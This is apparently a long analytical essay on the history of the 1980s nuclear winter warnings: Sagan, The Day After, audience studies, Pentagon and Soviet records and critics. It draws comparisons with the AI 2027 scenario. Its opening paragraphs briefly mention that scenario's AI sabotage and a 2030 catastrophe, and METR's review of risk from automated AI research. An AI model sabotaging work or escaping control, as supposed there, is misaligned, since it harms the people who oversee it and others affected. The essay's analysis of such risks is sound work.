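The takeoff has barely begun, if at all. In the scenario, AI makes research about 2 times faster at the end of 2026 and 2,000 times faster a year later. METR's estimate is relevant to the bottom of that range. Reaching a twofold speed-up on time makes it more likely that the feedback is real, but it is little evidence that research could run 250 times faster while people still had to build chips and wait for experiments. The Kuwait forecasters were similarly right that smoke would cool the ground below it, but wrong about how far the cooling would extend.

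No score yet directly tests the catastrophe, which the "race" ending places in 2030. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, although it thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Low risk in 2026 is consistent with both the scenario, in which nobody dies that year, and a future in which AI stays under control. Two earlier steps, the Chinese theft and the signs of sabotage, will be easier to check because both happen in 2027.

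## Surveys and experiments on what vivid warnings do to audiences

On November 20, 1983, three weeks after Sagan's *Parade* article came out, ABC broadcast *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear war. About 100 million Americans watched it, the largest audience a television film had ever drawn. Psychologists and pollsters ran dozens of studies of its effects, many of which questioned people before and after the broadcast.

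### The film and the panel

*The Day After* follows a doctor, a farming family and an airman in and around Kansas City and Lawrence, Kansas, as a crisis in Germany turns into a nuclear war. Several of the main characters survive the explosions but then get radiation sickness. ABC described the film as apolitical, and none of the characters takes a position on nuclear weapons. But according to *'Remember! It's Only a Movie!'* (Overpeck, 2012), the sources the writer listed all either supported disarmament or stressed how destructive a war would be. The director, Nicholas Meyer, said he wanted to "clobber sixty million people over the head".

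*Nuclear Autumn, Nuclear Winter* (Powell, 2023) points out that nobody in the film mentions nuclear winter. Several newspapers ran a story that compared the film with the TTAPS results and judged it not grim enough. A group of students in Denver who had been reading about nuclear winter thought the film made a nuclear war look too survivable. The audience studies therefore measured how people responded to a vivid picture of nuclear war, and provide little evidence of how they responded to the new theory.

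ABC followed the film with a live panel discussion, where Sagan told viewers about the theory. The network hoped the discussion would calm the political row, according to Mecklin in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. In the *Full transcript* (2016) of the programme, Sagan called it his "unhappy duty" to point out that the reality would be much worse. He said that even a small nuclear war, especially one aimed at cities, would bring freezing temperatures "pretty much globally" for months. The TTAPS model could not support that claim because it had only a single column of air.

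Sagan linked possible human extinction to a war of 5,000 to 7,000 megatons. A little later the host, Ted Koppel, asked another guest about a world in which 100 megatons would mean extinction, "whether literally or almost literally". Koppel's figure was at most a fiftieth of Sagan's. He had probably merged two of Sagan's claims, since Sagan thought a small war of 100 megatons could change the climate.

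The panelists also drew different lessons from the same warning. William F. Buckley, a conservative columnist, called Sagan's account "very good news", because the Soviet government would not attack if it expected an attack to destroy its own country. Sagan agreed. Henry Kissinger, a former Secretary of State, asked whether Americans were supposed to "make policy by scaring ourselves to death". Viewers who accepted Sagan's account could still conclude, like Buckley, that nuclear deterrence had become more reliable.

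### More worry, the same opinions

Campaigners for a nuclear freeze expected the film to win converts, while conservatives feared it would cause hysteria. Doctors from an antinuclear group kept the next day free to see distraught viewers. Overpeck reports that some people were badly upset, but the telephone hotlines received few calls. News stories often began with the most distressed viewers, even when they quoted as many calm ones.

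Schofield and Pavelchak (1989, *Fallout From The Day After*) surveyed households two weeks before the film *The Day After* was broadcast and again afterwards. In the second survey, people were thinking about nuclear war more, thought they were less likely to survive one, and had less wish to survive it. They also felt less able to help prevent one. But they were more likely to say they intended to act against nuclear war, especially if they had watched the film.

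Many of these changes also appeared in people who had not watched the film, and Schofield and Pavelchak thought the publicity around it had contributed. A before-and-after survey cannot separate the effects of that publicity from those of other news, such as the Soviet Union's walkout from the Geneva missile talks three days after the broadcast, which could have worried people whether or not they had watched.

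Fiske reviewed the early research in *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War* (1986). In two of the studies, by Feldman and Sigelman and by Oskamp and colleagues, people became considerably more pessimistic about shelters, medical care, food supplies and the chance of rebuilding the country. Feldman and Sigelman found that worry increased most among less-educated viewers. People also thought about nuclear war more if they had read about it in the newspaper or discussed it with someone. The extra attention faded after several weeks.

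Fiske cites 14 papers on the film, and none found an effect on the nuclear policies people preferred. Some were based on one classroom and others on national samples, with questions asked anywhere from minutes to months after the film. In a 1970 study, an earlier documentary about Hiroshima and Nagasaki also increased anxiety without changing policy views.

Support for a freeze may not have risen because 77 percent of Americans already favoured one by both superpowers, which left few people to persuade. That cannot explain why views on defence spending also stayed the same. Fiske's broader explanation is that people get their politics from their social groups, lifelong values and major historical events, and that the media mostly strengthen what people already feel. Overpeck describes two families whom a news programme interviewed about the film. The family that favoured a freeze thought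 the film would make people less complacent, while the other thought it was propaganda meant to disarm America.

The film also dealt with how terrible a nuclear war would be, which few people disputed. The political argument was about whether more weapons or fewer would prevent one.

Crossen, Smith and colleagues (1986, *Before and after the day after*) ran national telephone surveys before and after *The Day After* on the evening it was broadcast. Views on weapons and nuclear war stayed much the same, but Reagan unexpectedly benefited, apparently because the film led some viewers to rally behind him. Secretary of State George Shultz may have contributed by appearing on ABC straight after the film to explain that preventing nuclear war was already American policy.

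Researchers disagree about whether the film made nuclear war seem more likely. Fiske reports no effect on people's estimates of the likelihood of war or on their sense of political influence, but Schofield and Pavelchak found changes in both. Overpeck mentions a poll in which people thought war less likely afterwards. Powell averaged the answers to 44 poll questions and found that in 1982, 40 percent of Americans expected a nuclear war, compared with 39 percent in 1983 and 22.5 percent in 1991. The questions differed in wording and in how far ahead they looked, so the averages could miss a brief rise after the film, though they would probably show a large and lasting one.

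William Adams, one of Crossen's co-authors, later polled people before and after *Amerika*, a 1987 ABC series in which Soviet troops occupy the United States under a United Nations flag. According to the Ethics and Public Policy Center (1987), 49 percent of his sample thought the UN was doing a good job before the series, and 50 percent of those he polled again thought so afterwards.

### Fear needs something to do

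Frightening messages work in some settings. In *Appealing to Fear*, Tannenbaum and colleagues (2015) combined 248 samples with more than 27,000 people. On average, the messages shifted attitudes, intentions and behaviour by 0.29 standard deviations in the recommended direction. If the scores follow a bell curve, a typical person who received such a message moved further in that direction than about 61 percent of the comparison group. The messages worked better when they also told people what they could do.

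Many of those messages concerned health, and a person frightened of nuclear war has no remedy comparable to a smoker's option of quitting. The *Parade* article suggested that readers write to Reagan and the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, which Powell considers a very small remedy for such a large problem.

Powell also describes a study in which Diamond and Bachman distinguished worry about nuclear war from despair among American high-school seniors. Students who often worried tended to be more interested in politics, while those who expected annihilation and doubted that humanity would survive tended to be less interested. The study cannot show whether despair put them off politics or came from something else in their lives, but it is a reason not to treat every increase in fear as a sign that a warning has succeeded.

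### Nuclear winter and support for retaliation

*Public awareness of nuclear winter and implications for escalation control* (Ingram, 2023) describes a survey experiment from January 2023 that directly tested the effect of information about nuclear winter. The participants were 1,500 people in the United States and 1,500 in Britain, recruited through an online panel. Half of each group looked for one minute at two graphics about the deaths that various nuclear wars might cause, based on the famine study by Xia and colleagues. Everyone then read invented news reports in which Russia exploded three Hiroshima-size weapons over largely rural parts of Ukraine, and said which responses they would support.

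| People who supported a nuclear strike on Russia | Not shown the graphics | Shown the graphics |
|---|---|---|
| All Americans | 158 of 750 (21.1%) | 131 of 750 (17.5%) |
| Democratic voters | 96 (24.6%) | 66 (15.8%) |
| Other Americans | 62 (about 17%) | 65 (about 20%) |
| All Britons | 157 of 750 (20.9%) | 135 of 750 (18.0%) |
| Conservative voters | 38 (33.3%) | 27 (22.3%) |
| Other Britons | 119 (about 19%) | 108 (about 17%) |

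Ingram describes the national differences as falls of 16 and 13 percent, but these are relative figures. The gaps are 3.6 and 2.9 percentage points. He also calls the results statistically significant at the 95 percent level, though neither country's gap is significant at that level on its own. If the graphics had no effect, a gap at least as large as the American one would occur by chance about 8 percent of the time, and one at least as large as the British one about 15 percent of the time. When the two countries are combined, there are 315 supporters without the graphics and 266 with them, and a gap at least that large would occur by chance only about 2 percent of the time. The experiment is therefore reasonable evidence of a small effect.

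Ingram emphasised the much larger falls in support among voters for the governing parties. The rows for other voters come from subtracting those groups from the totals. In the United States, the whole fall came from Democrats, and support among other Americans was slightly higher in the group that saw the graphics. Democrats may have responded differently, but a result that appears in only one part of a sample needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

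The experiment also cannot isolate the effect of nuclear winter. The graphics included people killed directly by the weapons, and the group that saw them had first answered questions about how most people would die in a nuclear war. Everyone answered within minutes, so the effect may have faded as quickly as interest in *The Day After* did.

Still, a minute with two graphics may have changed some answers about policy, although a two-hour film had not. The most likely reason is that the graphics were relevant to the choice people had to make. They suggested that a growing nuclear war could starve people in the country that retaliated, which many respondents probably had not considered. Only 9.1 percent of Americans and 5.4 percent of Britons said they had a good understanding of nuclear winter from the debates of the 1980s. Even fewer had learned about it from recent news, culture or research.

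### Why a detailed story can seem likelier

Psychologists have tested more directly whether picturing an event makes people expect it. For *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (1978), John Carroll asked people shortly before the 1976 presidential election to imagine either Gerald Ford or Jimmy Carter winning. Those who imagined a Carter victory thought it more likely than those who imagined a Ford victory did.

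Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues (1985) asked students to imagine catching an invented disease. Those who read about familiar symptoms such as headaches thought they were more likely to catch it, while those who read about symptoms that were hard to picture thought they were less likely to. Describing an unfamiliar danger in easily pictured scenes may therefore make people think it more likely without giving them new evidence. *The Day After* did not clearly raise viewers' estimates of the chance of nuclear war, perhaps because Americans had been picturing one for decades.

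Adding detail to a scenario can make people judge it more likely, even when the detail makes it less likely. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described an experiment with 115 professional forecasters at a conference in July 1982. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983, and their average estimate was 0.14 percent. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* the two countries would suspend relations, and their average estimate was 0.47 percent.

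The second estimate should have been no higher than the first, because every future with both events also includes a suspension of relations. The invasion made the suspension easier to believe by supplying a reason for it. Tversky and Kahneman called this mistake the conjunction fallacy. In another test, they found that it became much rarer when people thought about how many individuals out of 100 fitted each description.

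Readers can make the same mistake with an AI scenario that assigns dates to events. If the scenario has five steps, each 80 percent likely given the ones before it, the chance that all five happen is about 33 percent (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). But a reader who finds each step convincing may think the whole scenario is about 80 percent likely.

A forecaster can reply that the story is only one route to the catastrophe. If there are three independent routes, each with a 33 percent chance, the chance that at least one leads to catastrophe is

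1 − 0.67 × 0.67 × 0.67 ≈ 0.70, or 70 percent

The catastrophe is then about twice as likely as any single route to it. This is a good reply, but it depends on how separate the routes are. If all three begin with the same 80 percent step, such as AI automating AI research, the total probability falls to about 64 percent, and adding more routes can never raise it above 80 percent. Nuclear winter is an extreme case of routes sharing a step. Many different wars could start it, but every route requires large amounts of soot to reach the upper atmosphere and stay there.

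People also tend to overlook possibilities that nobody has described to them. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) gave people lists of reasons why a car might not start and asked how often each would be to blame. When the researchers left several important causes off the list, people did not raise their estimates for "all other problems" enough to account for them. A reader of one vivid scenario may therefore overestimate the chance of that scenario and underestimate the chance of reaching the same outcome in other ways. These errors work in opposite directions, so it is hard to say whether the reader's overall fear is too high or too low.

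### Do AI catastrophe stories crowd out other worries?

Critics of warnings about AI catastrophe argue that talk of human extinction distracts people from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions and false information. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this claim in *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms* (2025), with three experiments involving 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its immediate harms or described its benefits.

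The headlines about catastrophe made participants more concerned about catastrophic risks but no less concerned about immediate harms, which still worried them more. The result counts against the idea that people have a fixed amount of worry to divide between dangers. It does not show how journalists or governments divide their time, which is more limited than people's capacity for worry.

Headlines are also much shorter than *AI 2027*, which readers follow month by month to one of two endings. *The Day After* is a closer comparison in length and emotional force, and its history suggests that such a story would hold attention for a few weeks without changing people's politics. But Americans in 1983 had lived with nuclear weapons for 38 years, and most had already made up their minds about a freeze. Many people have had far less time to form opinions about AI, so a vivid story could influence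 them more.

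## Government records: what the warnings changed

A warning can change policy without changing public opinion if officials study the science themselves, and American officials did so early. On August 15, 1983, eleven weeks before Sagan's article in *Parade*, scientists at Lawrence Livermore finished an internal study of how a nuclear war would affect the climate. According to Portside's *Investigating the Climate Impacts of Nuclear War* (2024), they assumed about 6,300 warheads with a combined yield of 5,300 megatons, and calculated that sunlight reaching the ground in the Northern Hemisphere could fall by 90 percent or more. They expected northern land to cool by 5 to 10°C on average, and by as much as 30°C in places. They thought their results broadly agreed with a draft of the TTAPS paper, but they had assumed that soot would leave the air at the normal rate, which they knew was wrong.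 By February 1984 the Defense Nuclear Agency, the Pentagon's office for studying the effects of nuclear weapons, was warning of "atmospheric trauma" in a briefing that the National Security Archive (2022) has published.

These documents show that people inside the government took the danger seriously, but not that the warnings changed policy. Showing that requires a record, made at the time, that links nuclear winter to a decision about weapons, targets or treaties. Interviews given decades later are weaker evidence, because people forget things and like to think their work mattered.

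### The Pentagon's answer to Congress

Congress held a hearing in September 1982, after Crutzen and Birks published their paper on smoke. Sagan, other nuclear winter researchers and their critics testified several times in 1984 and 1985. Congress also required the Secretary of Defense, Caspar Weinberger, to report by March 1985 on the science, on what it meant for weapons, arms control and civil defence, and on Soviet research.

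In *The Potential Effects of Nuclear War on the Climate*, Weinberger (1985) accepted that smoke from a major war could cool at least the middle latitudes of the Northern Hemisphere. But he wrote that nobody could predict even roughly how large the effect would be. He quoted a Pentagon advisory panel that could not rule out either months of freezing weather or "no long-term climatic effects."

Weinberger's strongest scientific point was about fires outside cities. Richard Small and a colleague had examined 3,500 hypothetical targets one by one, and their smoke estimate was more than 30 times lower than a comparable TTAPS figure in July and almost 300 times lower in January. This was a serious correction, but it did not apply to cities, which produced most of the smoke in the TTAPS baseline.

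On policy, Weinberger concluded that deterrence, arms control and the Strategic Defense Initiative (Reagan's missile shield) all "remain fundamentally sound". He presented existing programmes as answers to the climate problem. For example, newer weapons were more accurate and less powerful, and the total yield of the American stockpile had fallen by nearly a factor of four over about 20 years. But he acknowledged that the government had adopted these policies before anyone was investigating the climate effects of nuclear war, so any reduction they might have made in the danger of a nuclear winter was not their purpose.

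Weinberger also objected to studies that assumed attacks on cities, arguing that American strategy did not target the population. This was a weak reply, because the amount of smoke would depend on what burned, whatever the planners had aimed at. He wrote in the same report that deterrence meant threatening the military, political and economic assets that Soviet leaders valued most, and many of those were in cities.

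Representative Timothy Wirth drew the opposite lesson that month, saying on NBC that nuclear winter meant the country should build fewer weapons. Retro Report used the clip.

### What planners did with the theory

Congress was dissatisfied with Weinberger's report and ordered a new one for March 1986. It also urged the president to propose a joint study of nuclear winter to the Soviet Union. Meanwhile, the General Accounting Office, which investigates the government for Congress, asked officials what they had done about the theory.

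The American defence officials interviewed knew about nuclear winter but had neither planned nor considered any action. An official on the Joint Chiefs of Staff's planning staff said that the military had issued no new guidance. When planners assessed a strike's effects, they counted only the immediate blast damage and ignored fires, so they could not have been choosing targets to limit the smoke.

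The White House science office objected that the General Accounting Office, by discussing policy at all, was giving the theory more validity than it deserved. One of the science office's staff thought assessments of nuclear winter policy were at least four years away.

In 1985, the consulting firm Palomar Corporation warned in a 73-page report for the Defense Nuclear Agency that evacuating people from cities to the countryside "would not necessarily enhance long-term prospects for survival", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Report Warns Pentagon of Perils of a Nuclear Winter*. The Pentagon did not adopt the report as official policy. The Federal Emergency Management Agency, which was responsible for civil defence, told Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger that changing its plans would be impractical until scientists knew more.

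Defense Department spending on nuclear winter research rose from $400,000 in the 1983 fiscal year to a planned $2.5 million in 1986. The Energy Department was spending about $2 million a year.

### Reagan's diary and his missile shield

Reagan watched *The Day After* at Camp David six weeks before ABC broadcast it. In his *Diary Entry* for October 10, Reagan (1983) called the film "powerfully done" and wrote that it had left him "greatly depressed". He concluded that the country must do all it could to have a deterrent and prevent any nuclear war.

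By November 18, Reagan had decided how to respond to the film. In another *Diary Entry* (1983), he called it "anti-nuke" propaganda but wrote that the administration would "say it shows why we must keep on doing what we're doing". George Shultz's appearance on ABC two days later was part of this plan. Also on November 18, Reagan attended a briefing he called "most sobering" on the plan for responding to a nuclear attack. He wrote that the Soviets were so "paranoid about being attacked" that someone ought to tell them the United States had no intention of attacking.

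Reagan's diary is good evidence that he worried about nuclear war, but not that he worried about nuclear winter. He saw the film 20 days before the *Parade* article came out, nobody in the film mentions nuclear winter, and he doesn't mention it in either diary entry.

Reagan discussed nuclear winter in an interview on February 11, 1985. Asked whether his missile shield would protect cities or only missile sites, he said it should stop the missiles from reaching any target. According to the official transcript (Reagan Library, *February 11, 1985*, 1985), he also said that many reputable scientists thought a nuclear war could "wipe out the Earth as we know it". He recalled a volcanic eruption in the 1800s that had caused snow in July, and said of nuclear winter, "It's possible." Earlier in the interview, he had said he would continue research on the shield even if the Soviet Union agreed to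 deep cuts in weapons.

In the full answer, Reagan used nuclear winter to argue for missile defence, a programme he had announced seven months before the *Parade* article. Retro Report used part of the answer but left out that conclusion. After one comment about the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev, the film moves to the two men signing a treaty in December 1987, so a viewer could easily think that fear of nuclear winter had led Reagan to sign it.

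His argument also required an extremely good shield if Sagan's threshold was right. A shield that stopped 90 percent of the 10,400 explosions in the TTAPS baseline would still let through 1,040, which is within the range Sagan gave for the threshold.

### What Moscow did with the theory

Vladimir Aleksandrov and Georgiy Stenchikov made the best-known Soviet calculation of nuclear winter in 1983 by adapting an American climate model. Aleksandrov had worked at NCAR on several visits and knew American methods well. Weinberger called their model "borrowed" and "obsolete", and complained that Soviet scientists had also taken their smoke estimates from the worst cases in other people's work. He was right that this was not independent confirmation, but shared smoke estimates were a weakness of the American studies too. Turco and Thompson had also criticized the Soviet model harshly, but they later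 withdrew their criticism and praised the model as pioneering work.

The official Soviet position was that scientists had proved nuclear winter and that it would be disastrous for everyone. Soviet officials used this to argue against the American idea that a nuclear war could stay limited. According to Scouras and colleagues, the CIA concluded that the Soviet Union was using the theory for political purposes abroad.

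Leon Goure, an American specialist on Soviet civil defence, took a similar view at Senate hearings in October 1985. He testified that Soviet sources drew only one policy conclusion, that the United States should accept all Soviet arms control proposals. He saw no public sign that the theory had affected Soviet strategy or civil defence. *An Update of Soviet Research on and Exploitation of "Nuclear Winter," 1984-1986* (Goure, 1986) continued this work for the Defense Nuclear Agency.

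There is good evidence that the Soviet government used nuclear winter as propaganda, but its leaders may also have believed in it, since people can exploit a danger they fear. Reagan used the theory to support a policy he already had, and that does not prove he thought it false. Weinberger admitted that if Soviet leaders thought the issue might change their strategy, they had kept this hidden. His report also could not describe Gorbachev, whose views matter most here, because it was due on March 1, 1985, ten days before he came to power.

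(Aleksandrov disappeared in Madrid on March 31, 1985, during a trip to a conference. Some people have suggested that he defected and others that Soviet agents kidnapped him, but nobody has established what happened. His disappearance is therefore no guide to what Moscow thought of his results.)

Gorbachev could have learned about the research from his own advisers. The physicist Evgeny Velikhov had told Aleksandrov to work on nuclear winter in 1983 and later advised Gorbachev on arms control. *Citizen Scientist* (von Hippel and Kurokawa, 2021) describes how the American physicist Frank von Hippel worked with this group of advisers on ways to end the arms race. But these connections do not show what Velikhov told Gorbachev about nuclear winter, or whether it affected any decision.

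The most direct evidence is a remark Gorbachev made in 2000, reported in Salon's *Mikhail Gorbachev explains what's rotten in Russia* (2000). He said Russian and American models had shown that a nuclear war would cause a nuclear winter, and that knowing this was "a great stimulus to us" to act.

Gorbachev's remark deserves some weight because he made the decisions himself. But he made it about 15 years later, in an interview about the environment, when he was leading an international environmental organisation. The interviewer had asked whether the dangers from nuclear weapons and environmental damage had got worse, and nuclear winter connects the two. Gorbachev did not name a treaty, meeting or proposal that would have been different without it. The remark is reasonable evidence that nuclear winter added to his motives, but not of how much.

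### Influence on the debate and influence on arsenals

Paul Rubinson argues that nuclear winter influenced the American debate over nuclear weapons, despite disputes about the science, and that it also resonated in the Soviet Union. Some historians have dismissed it as a political movement. Rubinson's sources include the papers of an independent peace group in Moscow, so he does not rely only on official Soviet statements.

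In their 2024 review for Johns Hopkins University, Scouras and colleagues found "no definitive evidence" that the nuclear winter hypothesis had a significant effect on the arms reductions of the late 1980s. They thought it particularly speculative to call the hypothesis a major factor in ending the Cold War.

The nuclear winter hypothesis led to hearings, reports and a research programme, and it gave a new argument to people with very different aims. None of this shows that the American or Soviet government gave up any warheads because of it. In March 1986 the General Accounting Office found little evidence that it had helped restart arms talks. That finding came too early to settle whether the hypothesis influenced the 1987 treaty. But Sagan had wanted a limit on the total number of warheads, and the treaty instead banned American and Soviet land-based missiles of certain ranges. His threshold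 therefore does not seem to have shaped its terms.

Some popular accounts go well beyond the records. In 2016 The World reported that the Pentagon had at first accepted nuclear winter "as fact", and that this had helped protect the world from nuclear war. Weinberger's report contradicts the first claim, and the article cites no document for the second. The records are incomplete, however. Scouras and colleagues did not search for classified studies, and governments keep their targeting plans secret.

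### Why governments lost interest

According to Scouras and colleagues, interest in nuclear winter declined mainly because the Cold War ended. Both sides were reducing their arsenals, and research money went to more urgent subjects. They add that people could not agree on a policy response and that the science remained uncertain. Officials could also dismiss the findings as political, because some of the best-known researchers already opposed nuclear weapons.

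The timing does not fit their main explanation very well. In the literature they reviewed, publications peaked soon after the TTAPS paper and fell to one or two a year by 1987, while the Cold War was still going on. Their collection is selective, but the early drop suggests that the other explanations mattered from the start, or simply that researchers had finished the large reviews. The end of the Cold War better explains the long gap from 1994 to 2006. Some government work continued after the first decline. The National Security Archive reports that a 1988 interagency study projected "severe disruption" of food production, processing and distribution.

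The disagreement over policy was a serious obstacle. The same theory could support opposite conclusions, so agreement on how far temperatures would fall would not have settled it. Some people told the General Accounting Office that nuclear winter made massive cuts in nuclear weapons necessary. Others worried that smaller arsenals would make a war seem safer to fight, or that governments would start a new arms race in small, accurate weapons that burrow underground and cause fewer fires. Officials who wanted to keep the existing arsenal could argue that nuclear winter strengthened deterrence.

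The research that began in 2007 got even less official attention. By 2024 Congress had held no hearings on the new studies, and the governments of India and Pakistan had shown no interest in them. American agencies had paid for much of the research in the 1980s, but more of the money for the newer work came from other sources, including a task force of the Swiss foreign ministry, a Swedish doctors' group that opposes nuclear weapons, and the charitable funder Open Philanthropy. The American government still paid for the weapons laboratories' studies.

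The main exception was the defence act for fiscal year 2021, in which Congress required a new study of the environmental effects of nuclear war. Unredacted (2022) described this as putting the subject back on the agenda. Scouras and colleagues thought it reflected the concern of several members rather than of Congress as a whole. The resulting 2025 National Academies review gave officials no estimate of cooling or deaths to use in planning.

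The end of the Cold War cannot easily explain this second lack of interest. Scouras and colleagues think the risk of nuclear war has risen again because of Russia's invasion of Ukraine, China's growing arsenal and North Korea's weapons. They suggest that governments have a reason to stay silent, because if the United States publicised nuclear winter, its rivals might conclude that it would be too frightened to use its weapons, and its nuclear threats would become less credible. This is plausible, but governments could also be silent because they have forgotten about the subject.

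### A reader of AI 2027 in the White House

At least one senior American official has read *AI 2027*. In May 2025 Vice President JD Vance told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat that he had read the paper by one of Douthat's recent podcast guests, Daniel Kokotajlo. When Douthat asked whether the government could pause AI development if the technology seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause as well. He also thought the Catholic Church was better placed than the American government to give moral leadership on AI.

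Vance's interview, like Reagan's diary, shows that a leader had come across the warning and gives some idea of what he thought about the problem, but it does not connect the scenario to a decision. It is also unclear whether Vance got his worry about China from *AI 2027*. Competition with China drives much of the plot, but American politicians were already using it as an argument against slowing down.

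Laws and agreements on AI need the same test. A bill introduced in 2025 or 2026 came after *AI 2027*, but also after new AI models, company announcements and years of lobbying. Its sponsors might have written the same text without the scenario. A citation in the bill, in testimony at a hearing or in a negotiator's notes would show that people involved had used the scenario. Even then, it might only have supplied an argument for something they already wanted, as nuclear winter did for Reagan. Internal records would be better evidence, but they can take a long time to appear. The Livermore study of August 1983 became widely available only about 40 years later.

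## Arguments over vivid warnings, and how far the two cases match

In August 1983, the Livermore scientists calculated that nuclear war could cause severe cooling and told their own government, whereas Carl Sagan told the public and explained why in *Foreign Affairs* that winter. People have argued ever since about whether he was right to speak so early and so vividly, and scenarios of AI catastrophe have revived the argument.

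### Sagan's reasons for speaking early

Sagan argued that a nuclear war could do immense harm, that nobody could wait for certainty about it, and that the public therefore had to hear about the danger early. A weaker version of each claim would be easier to defend.

To show how much was at stake, Sagan counted the people who would never be born. If the population stayed at about 5 billion, people lived for 100 years and the species lasted another 10 million years, the number of future people would be

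5 billion × (10,000,000 ÷ 100) = 500 trillion

Carl Sagan concluded that extinction would be a million times worse than a war that killed "only" hundreds of millions. Counting only people already alive would make it about ten times worse.

Under the larger ratio, a one-in-a-million chance of extinction is as bad as the certain death of 500 million people. Almost any story about the end of humanity would then outrank almost any other problem, however weak the evidence. Sagan partly guarded against this by writing that it is wise to contemplate the worst "especially when its probability is not extremely small". But the biologists had given no probability, so his readers could not tell whether extinction met that condition.

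Later work makes extinction look less likely. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation reports that his team considered an attack with all of the world's 12,000 or so nuclear warheads and concluded that some people would probably survive the explosions, the fallout and the nuclear winter. Sagan's argument doesn't depend on extinction, though. The highest recent estimate of deaths from famine is 5 billion, and even a fraction of that would be reason enough to warn people.

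On whether to wait for more evidence, Sagan wrote that nobody could test the consequences of nuclear war by experiment, "at least not more than once". No experiment could test the whole chain from war to famine, but a few months could still bring useful evidence, and Sagan himself wrote that an accurate three-dimensional calculation would be helpful. American groups began publishing such calculations less than five months after his *Parade* article, and sharply reduced the estimated cooling from a January war.

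A short delay would not have slowed disarmament much. Sagan charted several proposals for reducing the arsenals. The fastest would have brought them below his threshold by about 2000, and another by about 2020. The best argument against waiting was political, since public attention to nuclear weapons was unusually high in autumn 1983 and might not have lasted.

Sagan also argued that the effects overlooked in earlier studies had "almost always tended toward the worst". Martin gives ozone loss as a counterexample. In 1981 the journalist Jonathan Schell argued that a nuclear war could end human life, mainly by destroying the ozone layer. But countries had been replacing their largest bombs with smaller ones, which send less of the gas that damages ozone into the stratosphere. When Crutzen and Birks ran their model for *Ambio* in 1982, they found no significant loss of ozone. Later corrections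 to nuclear winter itself went in both directions.

Sagan had a stronger case for going outside the government. He thought officials might resist the findings because they would be a "retroactive rebuke" to the people responsible for the arms race. The history of the Livermore study supports him, because the public could not easily read it for about 40 years. Martin adds that military researchers had been more interested in the immediate effects of nuclear weapons, which matter most for fighting and deterring a war.

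Even if scientists have a duty to speak early, they must still decide how confidently to speak. Sagan told *Foreign Affairs* readers that there appeared to be "no significant disagreement in the conclusions". In a footnote, he thanked the physicists Freeman Dyson and Victor Weisskopf and the arms control specialist George Rathjens, among others, for discussing or reviewing a draft. All three later criticised the work severely. Sagan may not have known their views when he wrote, but it was too early to report a consensus about a paper that *Science* had not yet published.

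### Emanuel's charges and the replies

In *Towards a scientific exercise*, a January 1986 comment in *Nature*, the MIT meteorologist Kerry Emanuel wrote that nuclear winter research had become "notorious for its lack of scientific integrity". He complained that researchers had not quantified the large uncertainties about fires and smoke, had used highly approximate global climate models, and had published in the popular press before peer review.

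His strongest complaint was about smoke. The TTAPS group had called its results imprecise and run dozens of cases, but it did not give a range for the total smoke that reflected how little anyone knew. Ten months later, *Uncertainties in the smoke source term for 'nuclear winter' studies* supported this complaint by showing how widely the published estimates varied.

The complaint about the models was scientifically fair, but it was weak evidence of dishonesty because the modellers described many of their simplifications. Emanuel praised the British study by Golding and colleagues of clouds above smoke plumes, while noting that its results also depended on assumptions. He was right that the publicity came first, but he gave no example of anyone concealing a result. The closest case is Sagan's decision to leave out a 30 percent correction, which he announced in *Foreign Affairs*, though *Parade*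 readers did not learn of it.

A newspaper column repeated the complaint about publicity, and three readers, Malone, Schluderberg and Woodwell, responded in March in *Scientists on nuclear winter*. Thomas Malone wrote that scientists, including some from the weapons laboratories, had reviewed the SCOPE report at a 1985 workshop, and that its volumes avoided policy advocacy. He added in a later letter that 300 scientists from more than 30 countries had worked on the study for three years. His letters defended SCOPE well, but they did not answer the complaint, which was about what Sagan had done in 1983.

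George Woodwell wrote that scientists had reviewed the study and circulated it widely before the 1983 Washington conference. He was defending his own work, since he had co-written the biologists' paper, but the review did take place. It may not have been a substitute for journal refereeing, because referees can stop a paper from appearing and this closed meeting of invited scientists could not. Donald Schluderberg agreed with the column, writing that activist scientists had also distorted the facts about supersonic aircraft and nuclear power.

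### Seitz's attack

Russell Seitz, a visiting scholar at Harvard, went further in the *Wall Street Journal* that November, accusing some scientists of an "unholy alliance with Madison Avenue", the centre of American advertising.

In *Foreign Affairs*, Sagan quoted a passage in which the biologists called a mass extinction "likely" after a superpower war. Seitz's best point was his claim that this passage did not appear in the version *Science* published. Sagan's footnote lists the paper as "in press", so he was probably quoting a draft. Seitz says the passage failed peer review but doesn't show why it was removed. Whatever the reason, *Foreign Affairs* readers got a more frightening claim than the one the biologists published, and Seitz says writers on nuclear strategy went on citing it.

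Seitz also collected harsh remarks from well-known scientists. Weisskopf told him, "The science is terrible, but, perhaps the psychology is good." Dyson called the study "atrocious" but asked who would want to be accused of favouring nuclear war. If Seitz reported him accurately, Dyson's remark is evidence that some critics stayed quiet for fear of how they would look. The remarks are much weaker evidence about the climate, because most come without reasons.

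His argument about probability was poor. He compared the model's long series of assumptions to 40 coin tosses that all had to come up heads, and said the odds approached those of being dealt a royal flush. Forty heads in a row is actually more than a million times less likely than a royal flush. More importantly, unlike a coin toss, an estimate of smoke can be somewhat too high or too low. Errors can partly cancel, and a result can still hold despite many small ones. The coin comparison fits a story in which particular events must happen, such as a theft or a vote, better than a climate model.

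Seitz played down the remaining danger as well. He wrote that the worst case was now temperatures warmer than the cool months in Palm Beach. He cited Schneider's estimate that July in the middle of America might be a little above 50°F, or 10°C, after a severe war. July there normally averages about 23°C, so this would be a drop of up to 13°C, enough by Sagan's figures to end American wheat and corn production.

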